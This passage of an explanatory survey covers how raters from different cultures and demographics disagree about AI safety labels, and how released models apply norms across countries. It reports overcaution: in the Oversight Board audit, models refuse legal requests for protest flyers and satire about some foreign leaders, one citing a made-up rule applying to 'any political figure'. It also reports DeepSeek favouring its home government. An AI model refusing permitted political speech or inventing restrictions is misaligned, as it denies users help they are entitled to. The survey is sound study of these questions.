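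In D3, differences between raters account for roughly a fifth of the variation in ratings. Cultural zones explain about 5% of that fifth, or 1% of the total. Raters in the African-Islamic and Latin American zones scored comments about 0.3 points higher on the five-point scale than raters in the English-speaking zone, and those in the Confucian zone scored them about 0.2 points lower. Within a zone, raters' general strictness had a standard deviation of about 0.64 points. A developer therefore can't predict a rater's strictness well from cultural zone alone.

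However, a small zone effect in this model doesn't rule out large disagreements about particular items. *β_C* is the same for every item, so it measures only whether a zone is stricter in general. If one zone objected to every insult to religion and another to every insult to women, the two could have identical averages while disagreeing about most of the content.

D3 also provides evidence that culture changes how demographics affect ratings. Among the youngest raters, women scored comments 0.26 points higher than men in the English-speaking zone but 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone. Saakyan and colleagues found no such interaction in the other seven datasets, but only D3 had balanced age and gender within each zone, so the others may have been unable to detect it.

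### Counting culturally sensitive items

Saakyan and colleagues next looked for individual items that divide cultures. They sorted countries into four quadrants by whether each is traditional or secular and whether it leans toward survival or self-expression. They call an item culturally sensitive if exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. A project that recruited nobody from that quadrant would label the item safe.

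The test has to cope with very small panels. For each quadrant, it starts by assuming that any share of people, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely to find the item unsafe, then updates that assumption using the votes. If *k* of *n* raters say "unsafe", the updated estimate follows a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution. The part of that distribution above one half is *P_q*, the probability that most people in quadrant *q* would call the item unsafe. The sensitivity score is

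*S_q = P_q × (1 − P_r) × (1 − P_s) × …*

where *r*, *s* and so on are the other quadrants with enough raters. A quadrant needs at least three votes. Its raters must also not all be of one gender or one age group, or, in some datasets, one ethnicity.

All five raters from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant called the comment about the Catholic Church harmful. When all *n* raters in a quadrant call a comment harmful, *P_q* is 1 − (1/2)^(*n*+1), which here is 1 − 1/64, or 0.984. None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expressive quadrant called it harmful, so their *P_q* is (1/2)^9, or 0.002. With only these two quadrants, the score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.002), or about 0.98. Each further quadrant with valid votes would multiply the score by another number below 1.

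Few items divide raters so clearly. In the main results, an item counts as culturally sensitive if its score is above 0.5, and an appendix gives the results for stricter cut-offs.

| Dataset | Eligible items | Sensitive at 0.5 | Sensitive at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | 9 | 11.1% | 0% |
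| D3 | 4,453 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 66 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The average is 10.5% at a cut-off of 0.5, hence the paper's headline figure of "roughly 10%". It falls to 3.4% at a cut-off of 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9.

At the lower cut-off, two unsafe votes out of twelve can be enough to make an item count as culturally sensitive. Suppose each quadrant has three raters, and both unsafe votes come from the same quadrant. The score is 0.6875 × 0.9375³, or 0.57, so the item counts as culturally sensitive at the lower cut-off but not at 0.7.

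Chance alone could produce many such items. If two groups of five raters had no cultural difference and each person had a 50% chance of calling an item unsafe, about 30% of items would pass the 0.5 cut-off and 7% would pass 0.7. If that chance were 20%, about 9% would pass the lower cut-off and 1% the higher. Lee and colleagues compared their CREHate rates with those of randomly mixed groups, but Saakyan and colleagues made no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 10% reflects culture. Their project page warns about the small number of raters per item in each quadrant.

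DICES-990 gives firmer evidence because each conversation has 52 ratings on average. Its rate also falls less between the two cut-offs than that of any other dataset except the tiny one from Jiang and colleagues. Of its 130 sensitive conversations, 107 drew objections only from Indian raters and 23 only from American raters, an imbalance that chance would be unlikely to produce.

The figure also depends on the threshold for an "unsafe" vote. On most of the rating scales, Saakyan and colleagues counted anything above "completely safe" as unsafe, to avoid missing harm. In D3, a rater who found a comment slightly offensive therefore counted the same as one who found it extremely offensive. By that standard, about 60% of D3's comments would be unsafe in the traditional, survival-oriented quadrant, far more than most platforms would want to block. The same rule would have made every item in the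 survey by Jiang and colleagues unsafe, so for that survey Saakyan and colleagues counted only ratings of "very upsetting" or higher.

A stricter threshold wouldn't necessarily lower the 10%. Some mildly offensive items would drop out, but others that every quadrant now calls unsafe might count as sensitive because only one quadrant would still object. Requiring exactly one quadrant to object also excludes items that split the quadrants two against two, which are just as contested. The 10% could be too low as well as too high, as Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge.

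They call the 10% a "false negative rate", which usually means the share of unsafe items that a test misses, but they divide by all eligible items, including safe ones. They also add up the items missed by leaving out each quadrant in turn, which no single project would do. A project that recruited only in secular, self-expressive countries would miss 359 of D3's comments, or 8%. One that left out only the secular, survival-oriented quadrant would miss 12, or 0.3%.

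None of these rates applies to ordinary chatbot traffic. D3 contains comments deliberately chosen because they were contested, and DICES-990 contains conversations meant to provoke unsafe answers. Requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets would presumably produce far less disagreement.

Recruiting the missing raters doesn't settle how to weigh their ratings. A majority can still outvote them, as it did on the Church comment. But Saakyan and colleagues warn that always siding with the quadrant that objects could lead to needless refusals and censorship.

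### Language models as substitute raters

Recruiting people on several continents is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could replace them. They trained two models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on human labels from D3, CREHate and DICES-990. They gave two others, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, a description of the cultural values and prompted them to answer as a rater from each quadrant would.

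The team compared the models with a rule that calls everything unsafe. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right with the share of unsafe items found. The models beat the rule on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. On D3, they matched the rule or did worse for the secular, survival-oriented quadrant and the traditional, self-expressive one. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use language models to replace human raters from different cultures. All four models were small, so we can't tell from this test how more capable ones would do.

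Models were more useful for choosing which items people should review. The team trained DeBERTa and Gemma to distinguish D3's 485 culturally sensitive comments from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 score of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Flagging every comment would have scored 0.67, so both gains were modest, and only Gemma's was statistically significant. Models trained on D3 also did poorly at finding sensitive items in CREHate and DICES-990. A developer could use such a model to decide which items to spend a limited rating budget on, but would first need labels from several cultures for similar content.

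### Judging whether a claim is true

Misinformation is largely missing from these experiments. DICES-990 includes it only as one of several reasons to call an answer unsafe. The closest large study, *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023), tested how well 34,286 people could recognize false claims about COVID-19. It collected 676,605 observations. According to MIT Sloan, most earlier research had focused on the West.

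*Understanding and Reducing Online Misinformation Across 16 Countries on Six Continents*, Rand's abstract of an earlier version of the study, reports that people who thought more analytically and had a stronger wish to be accurate were better at telling truth from falsehood in every country. People who valued democracy also did better, while political conservatives did worse in most countries.

Similar psychology across countries could make it easier to use ordinary people to rate misinformation. Guess, an outside researcher quoted in an article by Schoenberger, says the study shows that crowdsourcing can work across countries, as can reminders to think about accuracy and digital literacy tips. If so, a developer might get usable truth labels from local crowds without needing a separate theory of misinformation for each country.

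That conclusion is easier to accept for COVID-19 than for other subjects. Researchers can check a claim about a virus against medical evidence, so a rater who believes a false one has made a mistake. No such evidence can show that a rater is wrong to find the Church comment offensive. Many political claims combine a checkable fact with a judgement about who is to blame. Even people who agree that a claim is false may disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse to repeat it, add a correction or write it into a novel.

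## How much disagreement reflects values, vague rules or mistakes

Raters' countries and cultural zones explained only a small part of their disagreement in the crossed experiments. The rest doesn't necessarily reflect a conflict of values, because people with the same values can still give different labels if one of them misunderstands the task or the rule has two reasonable readings.

### Three sources of disagreement

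Oesterling and colleagues separate mistakes, policy ambiguity and value disagreement because each needs a different remedy. The table applies their distinction to the comment about the Catholic Church.

| Source | How it could arise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | A rater thinks the job is to judge whether the comment is true | Better training and quality control |
| Policy ambiguity | Two raters disagree about whether a rule on hate "based on religion" covers contempt for a church | Clearer wording |
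| Value disagreement | Two raters read the rule and the comment in the same way, but only one thinks such contempt is harmful | Deliberation about whose view to follow |

The wrong remedy can hide the cause of a disagreement. Retraining raters who object to the comment on religious grounds may bring their labels into line with everyone else's without changing their views. If the rule is vague, recruiting raters from ten more countries will produce more interpretations of it, which a developer may mistake for cultural differences.

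Oesterling and colleagues warn that ambiguity is often hard to separate from differences in values. They cite a principle that a chatbot should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who clarifies it has to decide whose idea of freedom to use. Similarly, if a policy team added a sentence allowing harsh criticism of religious institutions, raters would probably agree more often about the Church comment. But the team would have put free criticism ahead of believers' objections, and the extra agreement would only show that raters were following that choice.

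Sometimes raters disagree because the content is unclear, rather than the rule. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists ambiguous items, uncertain raters and genuine disagreement among the causes of varying labels. The joke about planting trees in Harlem may have been an ambiguous item, and rewording a hate policy would not have explained the reference.

### Working out a rater's rules from the labels

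A developer could ask raters to explain each label, but this takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer the rules that each rater seems to follow. They call the results Annotator Policy Models and build them in five steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads texts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and lists the words and phrases that matter for safety.
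2. The team removes near-duplicates and merges related phrases, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
3. Software marks which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. It records that a text mentions a weapon, not whether the mention is harmful.
4. For each rater, the team fits a simple model that predicts the rater's labels from the concepts. One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the total is high enough. The other is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts, and predicts "unsafe" if any rule applies. Both versions treat a text as safe until something in it counts against it.
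5. The team compares two raters' models and picks out the concepts or rules that only one of them uses.

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on labels from five language models. Their headline accuracy was more than 80%, but on BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% depending on the model and the version of the method. On the dataset's own labels, accuracy was 90% or 91%. In another test, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when playing one rater and drugs as safe when playing another. The fitted models recovered this difference, although two human raters would rarely differ so neatly.

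For human labels, the team used DICES-350, a smaller set of conversations like those in DICES-990. Each of 123 people rated all 350 conversations. The team wrote a new list of concepts that also covered what the user and the chatbot were doing, then compared each rater's model with one fitted to safety experts' labels.

Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot answered safely. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because the task was to judge only the chatbot's answer. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question that might keep a harmful discussion going. The experts had labelled such answers safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover either case, so Oesterling and colleagues attribute these objections to policy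 ambiguity.

That classification depends on the researchers' judgement, because the fitted rules show what makes a rater choose "unsafe" but not why. A rater who found the instructions unclear and one who believes that changing the subject condones bigotry would produce the same rule, so some of what the team calls ambiguity may be value disagreement.

The team also fitted models to the majority labels of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered warmly before asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters, unlike less educated ones, objected to an answer that suggested tea for a cough, which someone could take as medical advice. The study used only 350 conversations, so rules this specific may rest on very few examples. Oesterling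 and colleagues don't claim that age or education causes the differences, and they don't estimate how much of the disagreement comes from values, vague rules or mistakes.

### Do clearer instructions make raters agree?

One way to measure the effect of vague rules is to clarify them and see how much disagreement remains. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), participants judged tweets about the European refugee crisis, some after seeing Twitter's definition of hate speech. The definition didn't consistently increase agreement, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, where 1 would be perfect, and it had little effect on which tweets people called hateful. Either the definition was too vague to help or people relied on their own opinions anyway.

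*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a more careful procedure. The researchers used about 50 trial examples to find and fix gaps in their guidelines before five people labelled each item. All five chose different labels only about 1% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement, but it is weak evidence, because a rule with two possible readings would usually split five raters three to two or four to one rather than produce five different answers.

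Experts can also disagree for reasons that better instructions won't remove. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts disagreed when they judged the safety of mental health AI. The paper attributes this to their clinical philosophies, not their demographics. Recruiting a balanced mix of ages and ethnicities wouldn't necessarily capture this kind of disagreement.

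Simple mistakes can also produce a lot of disagreement. If two raters have identical views but each independently mislabels 10% of items, they will disagree on 18% of items (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Raw disagreement therefore overstates differences in values when a task asks for people's own opinions. Under a strict code like OpenAI's, it can also understate how much their values differ.

### One hundred people and 150 prompts

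In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) gave raters no policy, which avoided the problem of an ambiguous one. They asked 100 people in the United States to use their own values to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The only fixed points on the scale were a question about the weather in Seattle at the low end and a request for help with trafficking children at the high end. Everyone rated every prompt, which produced 15,000 ratings.

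To get prompts that people would disagree about, the team took 5,692 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024 and had a DeepSeek model write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then selected 150 that covered a wide range of subjects, mostly from the middle of the harm scale. One of the prompts that divided people most was a question that either a nurse or someone in crisis could send, about which objects are mentioned most often in the academic literature in cases of self-harm.

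Li and colleagues then tested how well different kinds of information explained the ratings. Features of the prompt, such as the kind of harm and the values at stake, explained 27.3% of the variance. Prompts about immediate physical dangers or crimes got higher ratings than those about psychological or social harm.

Raters' traits, including demographics, moral values and empathy, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits. People who used social media more or had more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

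The design partly explains these low figures. As in the analysis of cultural zones, the model measured only whether people with a given trait were stricter in general. Li and colleagues also note that most of the variation came from the prompts, which left less for traits to explain.

Prompt features and rater traits together leave roughly two-thirds of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part is probably a mix of real disagreement about particular prompts and carelessness or mood. Each person rated each prompt only once, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether a rating was a firm opinion or a mistake.

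Li and colleagues' tests of language models help a little, because a model can't learn to predict random mistakes. The team gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50, then measured the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Average error |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.263 |
| The group's average ratings of 100 prompts | 0.254 |
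| A written summary of the person's values | 0.233 |
| The person's own ratings of 100 prompts | 0.196 |

Giving the model a person's own ratings reduced its prediction error from about 26 points to about 20 on the raters' scale, while giving it the group's average barely helped. GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4.1, with an error of 0.195. People were consistent enough for their past ratings to be useful, but that consistency doesn't necessarily reflect their values. Given a few ratings from someone who rarely goes above 40, a model can predict that person's other ratings better, even if it has learned nothing about what they consider harmful.

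WildGuard, a specialized safety classifier, had an error of 0.364 using its probability scores and 0.403 using its yes-or-no verdicts, compared with 0.386 for random guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because WildGuard's developers built it to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, not to predict a 100-point rating. But it still shows how much information a yes-or-no verdict loses on borderline prompts.

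### Why small average effects can matter

A rater trait, like cultural zone, can explain little of the disagreement overall and still determine the labels of particular items. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts, of which 50 insult a religion. Religious and non-religious raters agree about the other 950, but 80% of religious raters and 30% of non-religious raters call the insults unsafe. The gap between the groups averages only 2.5 percentage points across the dataset, but the majority label on the 50 insults depends on what share of the raters are religious.

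Li and colleagues found some effects of this kind. For example, harm to children raised ratings more among some racial and political groups than others, and people who put more weight on authority and power reacted more strongly to sexual content. Each effect was small, and a sample of 100 people can't show whether the same pattern holds for the whole country.

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between groups in a larger pool of raters. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 AI-generated images, each with the prompt that produced it. The 637 raters lived in the United States or Britain, and the team recruited roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each image got 20 to just over 30 ratings. Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they personally found the image and how harmful they thought other people would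 find it.

| Group | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |

Age made almost no difference to the average personal score, which was 0.96 or 0.97 in all three age groups. The differences by gender and ethnicity were statistically significant but modest. After adjusting for the image's topic and other demographics, the team found a 0.55 probability that a woman's personal score was higher than a man's, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest ethnic difference was between Black and White raters, with a probability of 0.57.

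The gaps between groups depended partly on the wording of the question. When raters judged harm to other people instead of harm to themselves, the gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09 points, and the gap between Black and White raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20. Many people apparently knew that an image would upset others even if it didn't upset them. Raters who are asked only whether an image is "harmful" have to decide whether to consider themselves or others, so disagreement caused by a vague rule could look like a difference in values.

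Differences on some images were again larger than the modest averages suggest. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the "bias" category that the remaining raters would probably have passed. But each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so the repeated draws mostly used the same people, and some of these cases could be due to chance. The team had also deliberately chosen disputed images, as D3's creators had done with comments.

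Combining traits sometimes revealed more cohesive groups. Black raters from Generation Z agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else, while the ratio for Generation Z as a whole was 1.04. But the groups are imprecise. "East Asian" in DIVE includes people whom the recruitment site lists as Middle Eastern, and "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians, so an average for either group combines people from very different societies.

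### Why group labels predict individuals poorly

An earlier American experiment, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), compared how people's identities and beliefs affected their ratings of posts. In the experiment, 641 people rated 15 posts, five of which were prejudiced against Black people, including "Where is white history month?" Participants then answered questions about free speech, racism, empathy and other attitudes.

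Black participants rated the five posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Beliefs made a bigger difference, with people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs finding the posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation between people. Part of that correlation is to be expected, since someone who denies that racial inequality exists is unlikely to object to a post that does the same. The association was in the same direction but weaker when 173 people rated a broader set of 571 posts, with only six ratings per post.

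The effect of a belief also depends on the content. Conservative participants rated the prejudiced posts less offensive than liberals did, but tended to rate posts in African American English more offensive. In Li and colleagues' study, liberals gave lower ratings on average. A developer therefore can't assume that either side is generally stricter.

Small panels make group effects hard to detect. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) looked for comments whose ratings cluster at opposite ends of the scale in four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. In the two datasets with about five or six raters per comment, some splits remained however they grouped the raters. This can happen when there are very few ratings. For example, if five people give scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of them are still divided. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos recommend about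 20 raters per item.

Ethnicity helped explain disagreement among raters in three of the four datasets, but the measured effect for African American raters was negative in DICES-350 and positive in DICES-990.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics can predict an individual's ratings. They combined five datasets on offensiveness, chatbot safety, politeness, intimacy and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States. They trained versions of Meta's language model Llama 3 to predict each person's rating of a text. One version was given only the text, another was also given the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third was given the text and an identification number for the rater.

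When the model was tested on new texts rated by people whose ratings it had seen in training, demographics improved its predictions a little and rater ID numbers improved them much more. Demographics added almost nothing for raters who weren't in the training data. The model had apparently used demographics to identify individual raters, which was possible if, say, only one was an Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree. Predictions improved most for people with unique combinations of traits and didn't improve consistently for people whose profile many others shared.

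These results cover only American raters, so they don't show whether nationality predicts judgements of harm. But cultural zones explained little in D3, so there is little reason to expect a country label to predict individuals' judgements much better. Developers can use country and demographic labels to check whether a rater pool has left out people who might see an item differently. To predict what one person will consider harmful, they need some of that person's own judgements.

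Giving a language model a demographic description can make its estimate of a group's ratings worse. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models on three of the same five tasks. Without a description, the models came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. Adding a description generally moved the predictions toward the actual ratings of majority groups but away from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness.

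Occhipinti and colleagues asked a large Llama model to answer as a woman. One item was a Reddit comment criticizing religious politicians who tell women what they can do with their bodies. The model gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all". Of the four women who had rated the comment, two chose that answer, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive".

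## How released models apply norms across countries

Rating experiments compare people with one another. Researchers can also compare people with finished datasets and models, or send a model similar requests about different countries and see whether its answers change.

### Whose judgements the labels match

NLPositionality, a 2023 study by Sebastin Santy and colleagues, was an early test of this kind. The team collected 16,299 new ratings from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. The volunteers rated 600 items from two existing datasets, one on whether everyday behaviour is socially acceptable and the other on hate speech. For each demographic group, the team calculated how closely the group's ratings aligned with the original labels and with the labels produced by several models, including GPT-4.

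The labels and models mostly agreed best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. They agreed least with non-binary people and non-native English speakers. This supports the common view that AI systems encode Western norms, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of countries, because nearly all the hate speech raters in Saakyan and colleagues' analysis came from one cultural zone.

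The measure was also a correlation, which ignores overall strictness. If a model scored every text one point harsher than Indian raters, the correlation would be perfect, even though the model would block more than those raters wanted.

### Flyers against kings and presidents

Newer audits test how models respond to requests about particular countries. For the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers tested ten commercial models in March 2026. The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews content decisions at Meta, which funds it through a trust. One of the ten was Meta's, and the others came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

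The team chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or hardly enforce them. In each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole.

Two of the seven prompts were requests for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three were requests for opinions, and two were for material that justified or depicted violence. The team sent each prompt five times, in English, from an Australian internet address. They switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters so that any refusal would come from the model itself.

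On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The confidence interval ran from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

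Refusal rates for eight of the ten models show that the gap was large for some and absent for others. The Board uses "Claude Sonnet 4" as shorthand for Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
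| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Google's two models behaved so differently that a single company-wide rule probably doesn't explain the results. Claude Sonnet 4's answers were also inconsistent. It made the flyer every time when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles, and refused every time when it was Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. Yet in refusing to make a flyer about Turkey's president, it cited a supposed rule that applied to "any political figure, regardless of country".

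Gemini 3 Pro gave a legal reason for refusing a request from Australia for a flyer against the Thai king. It replied that it couldn't generate "content that critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to a monarch. Making such a flyer is legal in Australia.

The difference between jurisdictions appeared only in requests for critical material. Models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions, and they refused nearly all the requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to answer that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. The reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57% of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 12% for permissive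 ones. This advice seems to reflect the danger to protesters more than support for the governments.

### A restriction that follows the topic

The Oversight Board found that the models' restrictions depended on the country a request was about. Someone organizing a protest in Brisbane about events in China could get less help than someone protesting about events in Chile. The models were also less willing to satirize the king of Thailand than the king of England, which should not have happened if they simply applied Western norms. If the companies had deliberately localized their models, that restriction should have affected only users in Thailand, just as xAI said its limits on Grok's image editing would depend on the user's location.

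The Board could not determine the cause. One of its members, Nicolas Suzor, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. For example, safety training might teach a model to avoid anything that sounds illegal or dangerous, and the model might then extend that caution to any country with harsh speech laws.

Training data is another possible route. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a separate study in which American researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. The researchers concluded that government-influenced text in languages other than English can affect American models, but they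 found no evidence that governments had intentionally tried to influence chatbots.

The wording of the Board's prompts suggests a more innocent explanation for some refusals. The flyer request began by mentioning a protest in the country concerned, and it didn't mention Australia. A model could reasonably have responded as if the user were in Bangkok, where distributing the flyer might lead to prison. The Board could have tested this by adding "I live in Brisbane" to half the requests, but it didn't vary the user's location or language.

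The refusals also did not always match speech laws. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, but only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer requested about Turkey's president, although Turkey was in the restrictive group. Refusals may depend as much on how controversial a subject is as on the law.

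DeepSeek's opinions about China fit another explanation, a bias toward the developer's home government. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its opinions about them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of 56. DeepSeek-R1 favoured the Turkish authorities only 2% of the time, so it didn't favour all restrictive governments equally.

The Board cautions that it used few prompts and that models change often, so its figures are a poor guide to any current product. It also counted a limerick that contained no criticism as a refusal, so a model that merely knew little about Cambodia's king could be marked as refusing. The Board's report contains no response from the companies. The Associated Press had emailed several of them for comment by the time its story appeared.

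### Which norms a model treats as universal

A model can misjudge how widely a norm applies, either by telling everyone to follow one country's custom or by treating a protection that everyone should have as a local custom. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error inflation and the second deflation. The researchers tested 21 models on 3,323 norms, of which they had labelled 975 as universal, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 as specific to one of 49 countries, such as a Chinese rule against sticking chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice.

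The team asked about the norms in three formats:

- The model labelled each norm as universal or specific.
- The model chose the norm's origin from a list of four countries, "universal" and "none of the above".
- The model considered four countries one at a time and said whether the norm was specifically tied to each.

The first figure in each table cell is the deflation rate, the share of universal norms that the model treated as local. The second is the inflation rate for local norms.

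| Model | One label | Multiple choice | One country at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0% / 3.4% | 19.5% / 5.4% | 0.2% / 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50.8% / 1.2% | 5.9% / 6.0% | 0.1% / 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.2% / 5.5% | 4.1% / 6.3% | 0.0% / 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8% / 4.2% | 7.7% / 5.1% | 0.1% / 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5% / 3.1% | 18.4% / 1.8% | 1.4% / 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 seems to treat most universal norms as local when it has to choose one label, but almost none of them when it considers countries one at a time. Deflation (treating a universal norm as local) was the more common error for 14 of the 21 models in the first format, while inflation (treating a local norm as universal) was more common for all 21 in the last. A study that used only one format could have concluded that models relativize human rights, or that they impose local customs on everyone, depending on how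 it worded the question.

Part of the reversal comes from a change in what counts as an error. In the first format, a model inflates a norm if it calls the norm universal. In the last, it inflates a norm if it answers yes for even one country besides the official source, which is a much weaker claim. A model that linked the chopstick rule to Japan as well as China would be counted as inflating it, even though Japanese etiquette has the same rule.

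The last format also made deflation difficult, because a model could make that error only by agreeing that a norm such as the ban on torture "would not be a general expectation in most other cultures".

In a further test, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 plausible statements that misrepresented where a norm applies, and the 21 models had to say whether each was accurate. The results exclude Claude Haiku 4.5, which often replied that it was designed for software work. The other models accepted the error, or added a new one, in 29% to 51% of cases. They erred on 4% to 17% of claims that a local custom applies to everyone, but on 48% to 87% of claims that a universal norm is specific to one country.

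Models that were good at labelling norms did no better on this test. The correlation between the two results was 0.09, and the six models that had labelled at least 97% of norms correctly still failed on 40% to 42% of the statements. Liang and colleagues call these failures "harmful", which is a strong word for some of them, because wrongly agreeing that a widespread rule comes from one country doesn't imply that people elsewhere can ignore it.

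### Where the universal norms came from

These error rates are reliable only if the norms were labeled correctly. Of the 975 universal norms, 647 came from existing safety and ethics benchmarks and only 176 from human rights treaties and other international law. The rest came from medical ethics standards and psychological theories of values. The benchmarks included AILuminate and BeaverTails, so some norms counted as universal partly because an earlier safety taxonomy or dataset had included them.

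Another 156 came from Social Chemistry 101, the dataset on everyday behaviour. Santy and colleagues had found that its labels best matched the judgements of people in English-speaking countries. Model answers that differed from those judgements could therefore count as denying a universal norm when they only departed from a Western one.

Three annotators saw each candidate norm with its proposed label and said whether they agreed. Showing them the label probably encouraged agreement. The team kept a norm only if at least two annotators confirmed the label, and discarded 1,022 of the 4,345 candidates. Many of the discarded norms concerned hospitality, religious food rules or respect for family, where a widely shared value takes a local form. All three annotators agreed on 97% of the remaining norms.

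Two people later labelled 100 of the remaining norms from scratch, and their agreed answers matched the official labels 94% of the time. So the distinction is clear for the norms in the benchmark, but the benchmark excludes most of the norms on which people disagree. It also has no category for norms that many countries share and others reject. India and Singapore punish insults to religion, but the United States does not, so neither "universal" nor "specific to one country" describes a rule against such insults.

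### Safe but inappropriate

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) starts from local norms instead of trying to sort norms into universal and local ones. Teams in Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan wrote prompts about their own laws, religions and customs, then translated them into local languages, producing 6,448 prompts in all. Each prompt pairs a short text, usually a question such as "Should I gift this?", with a picture. Neither is sensitive alone, but together they raise a local problem.

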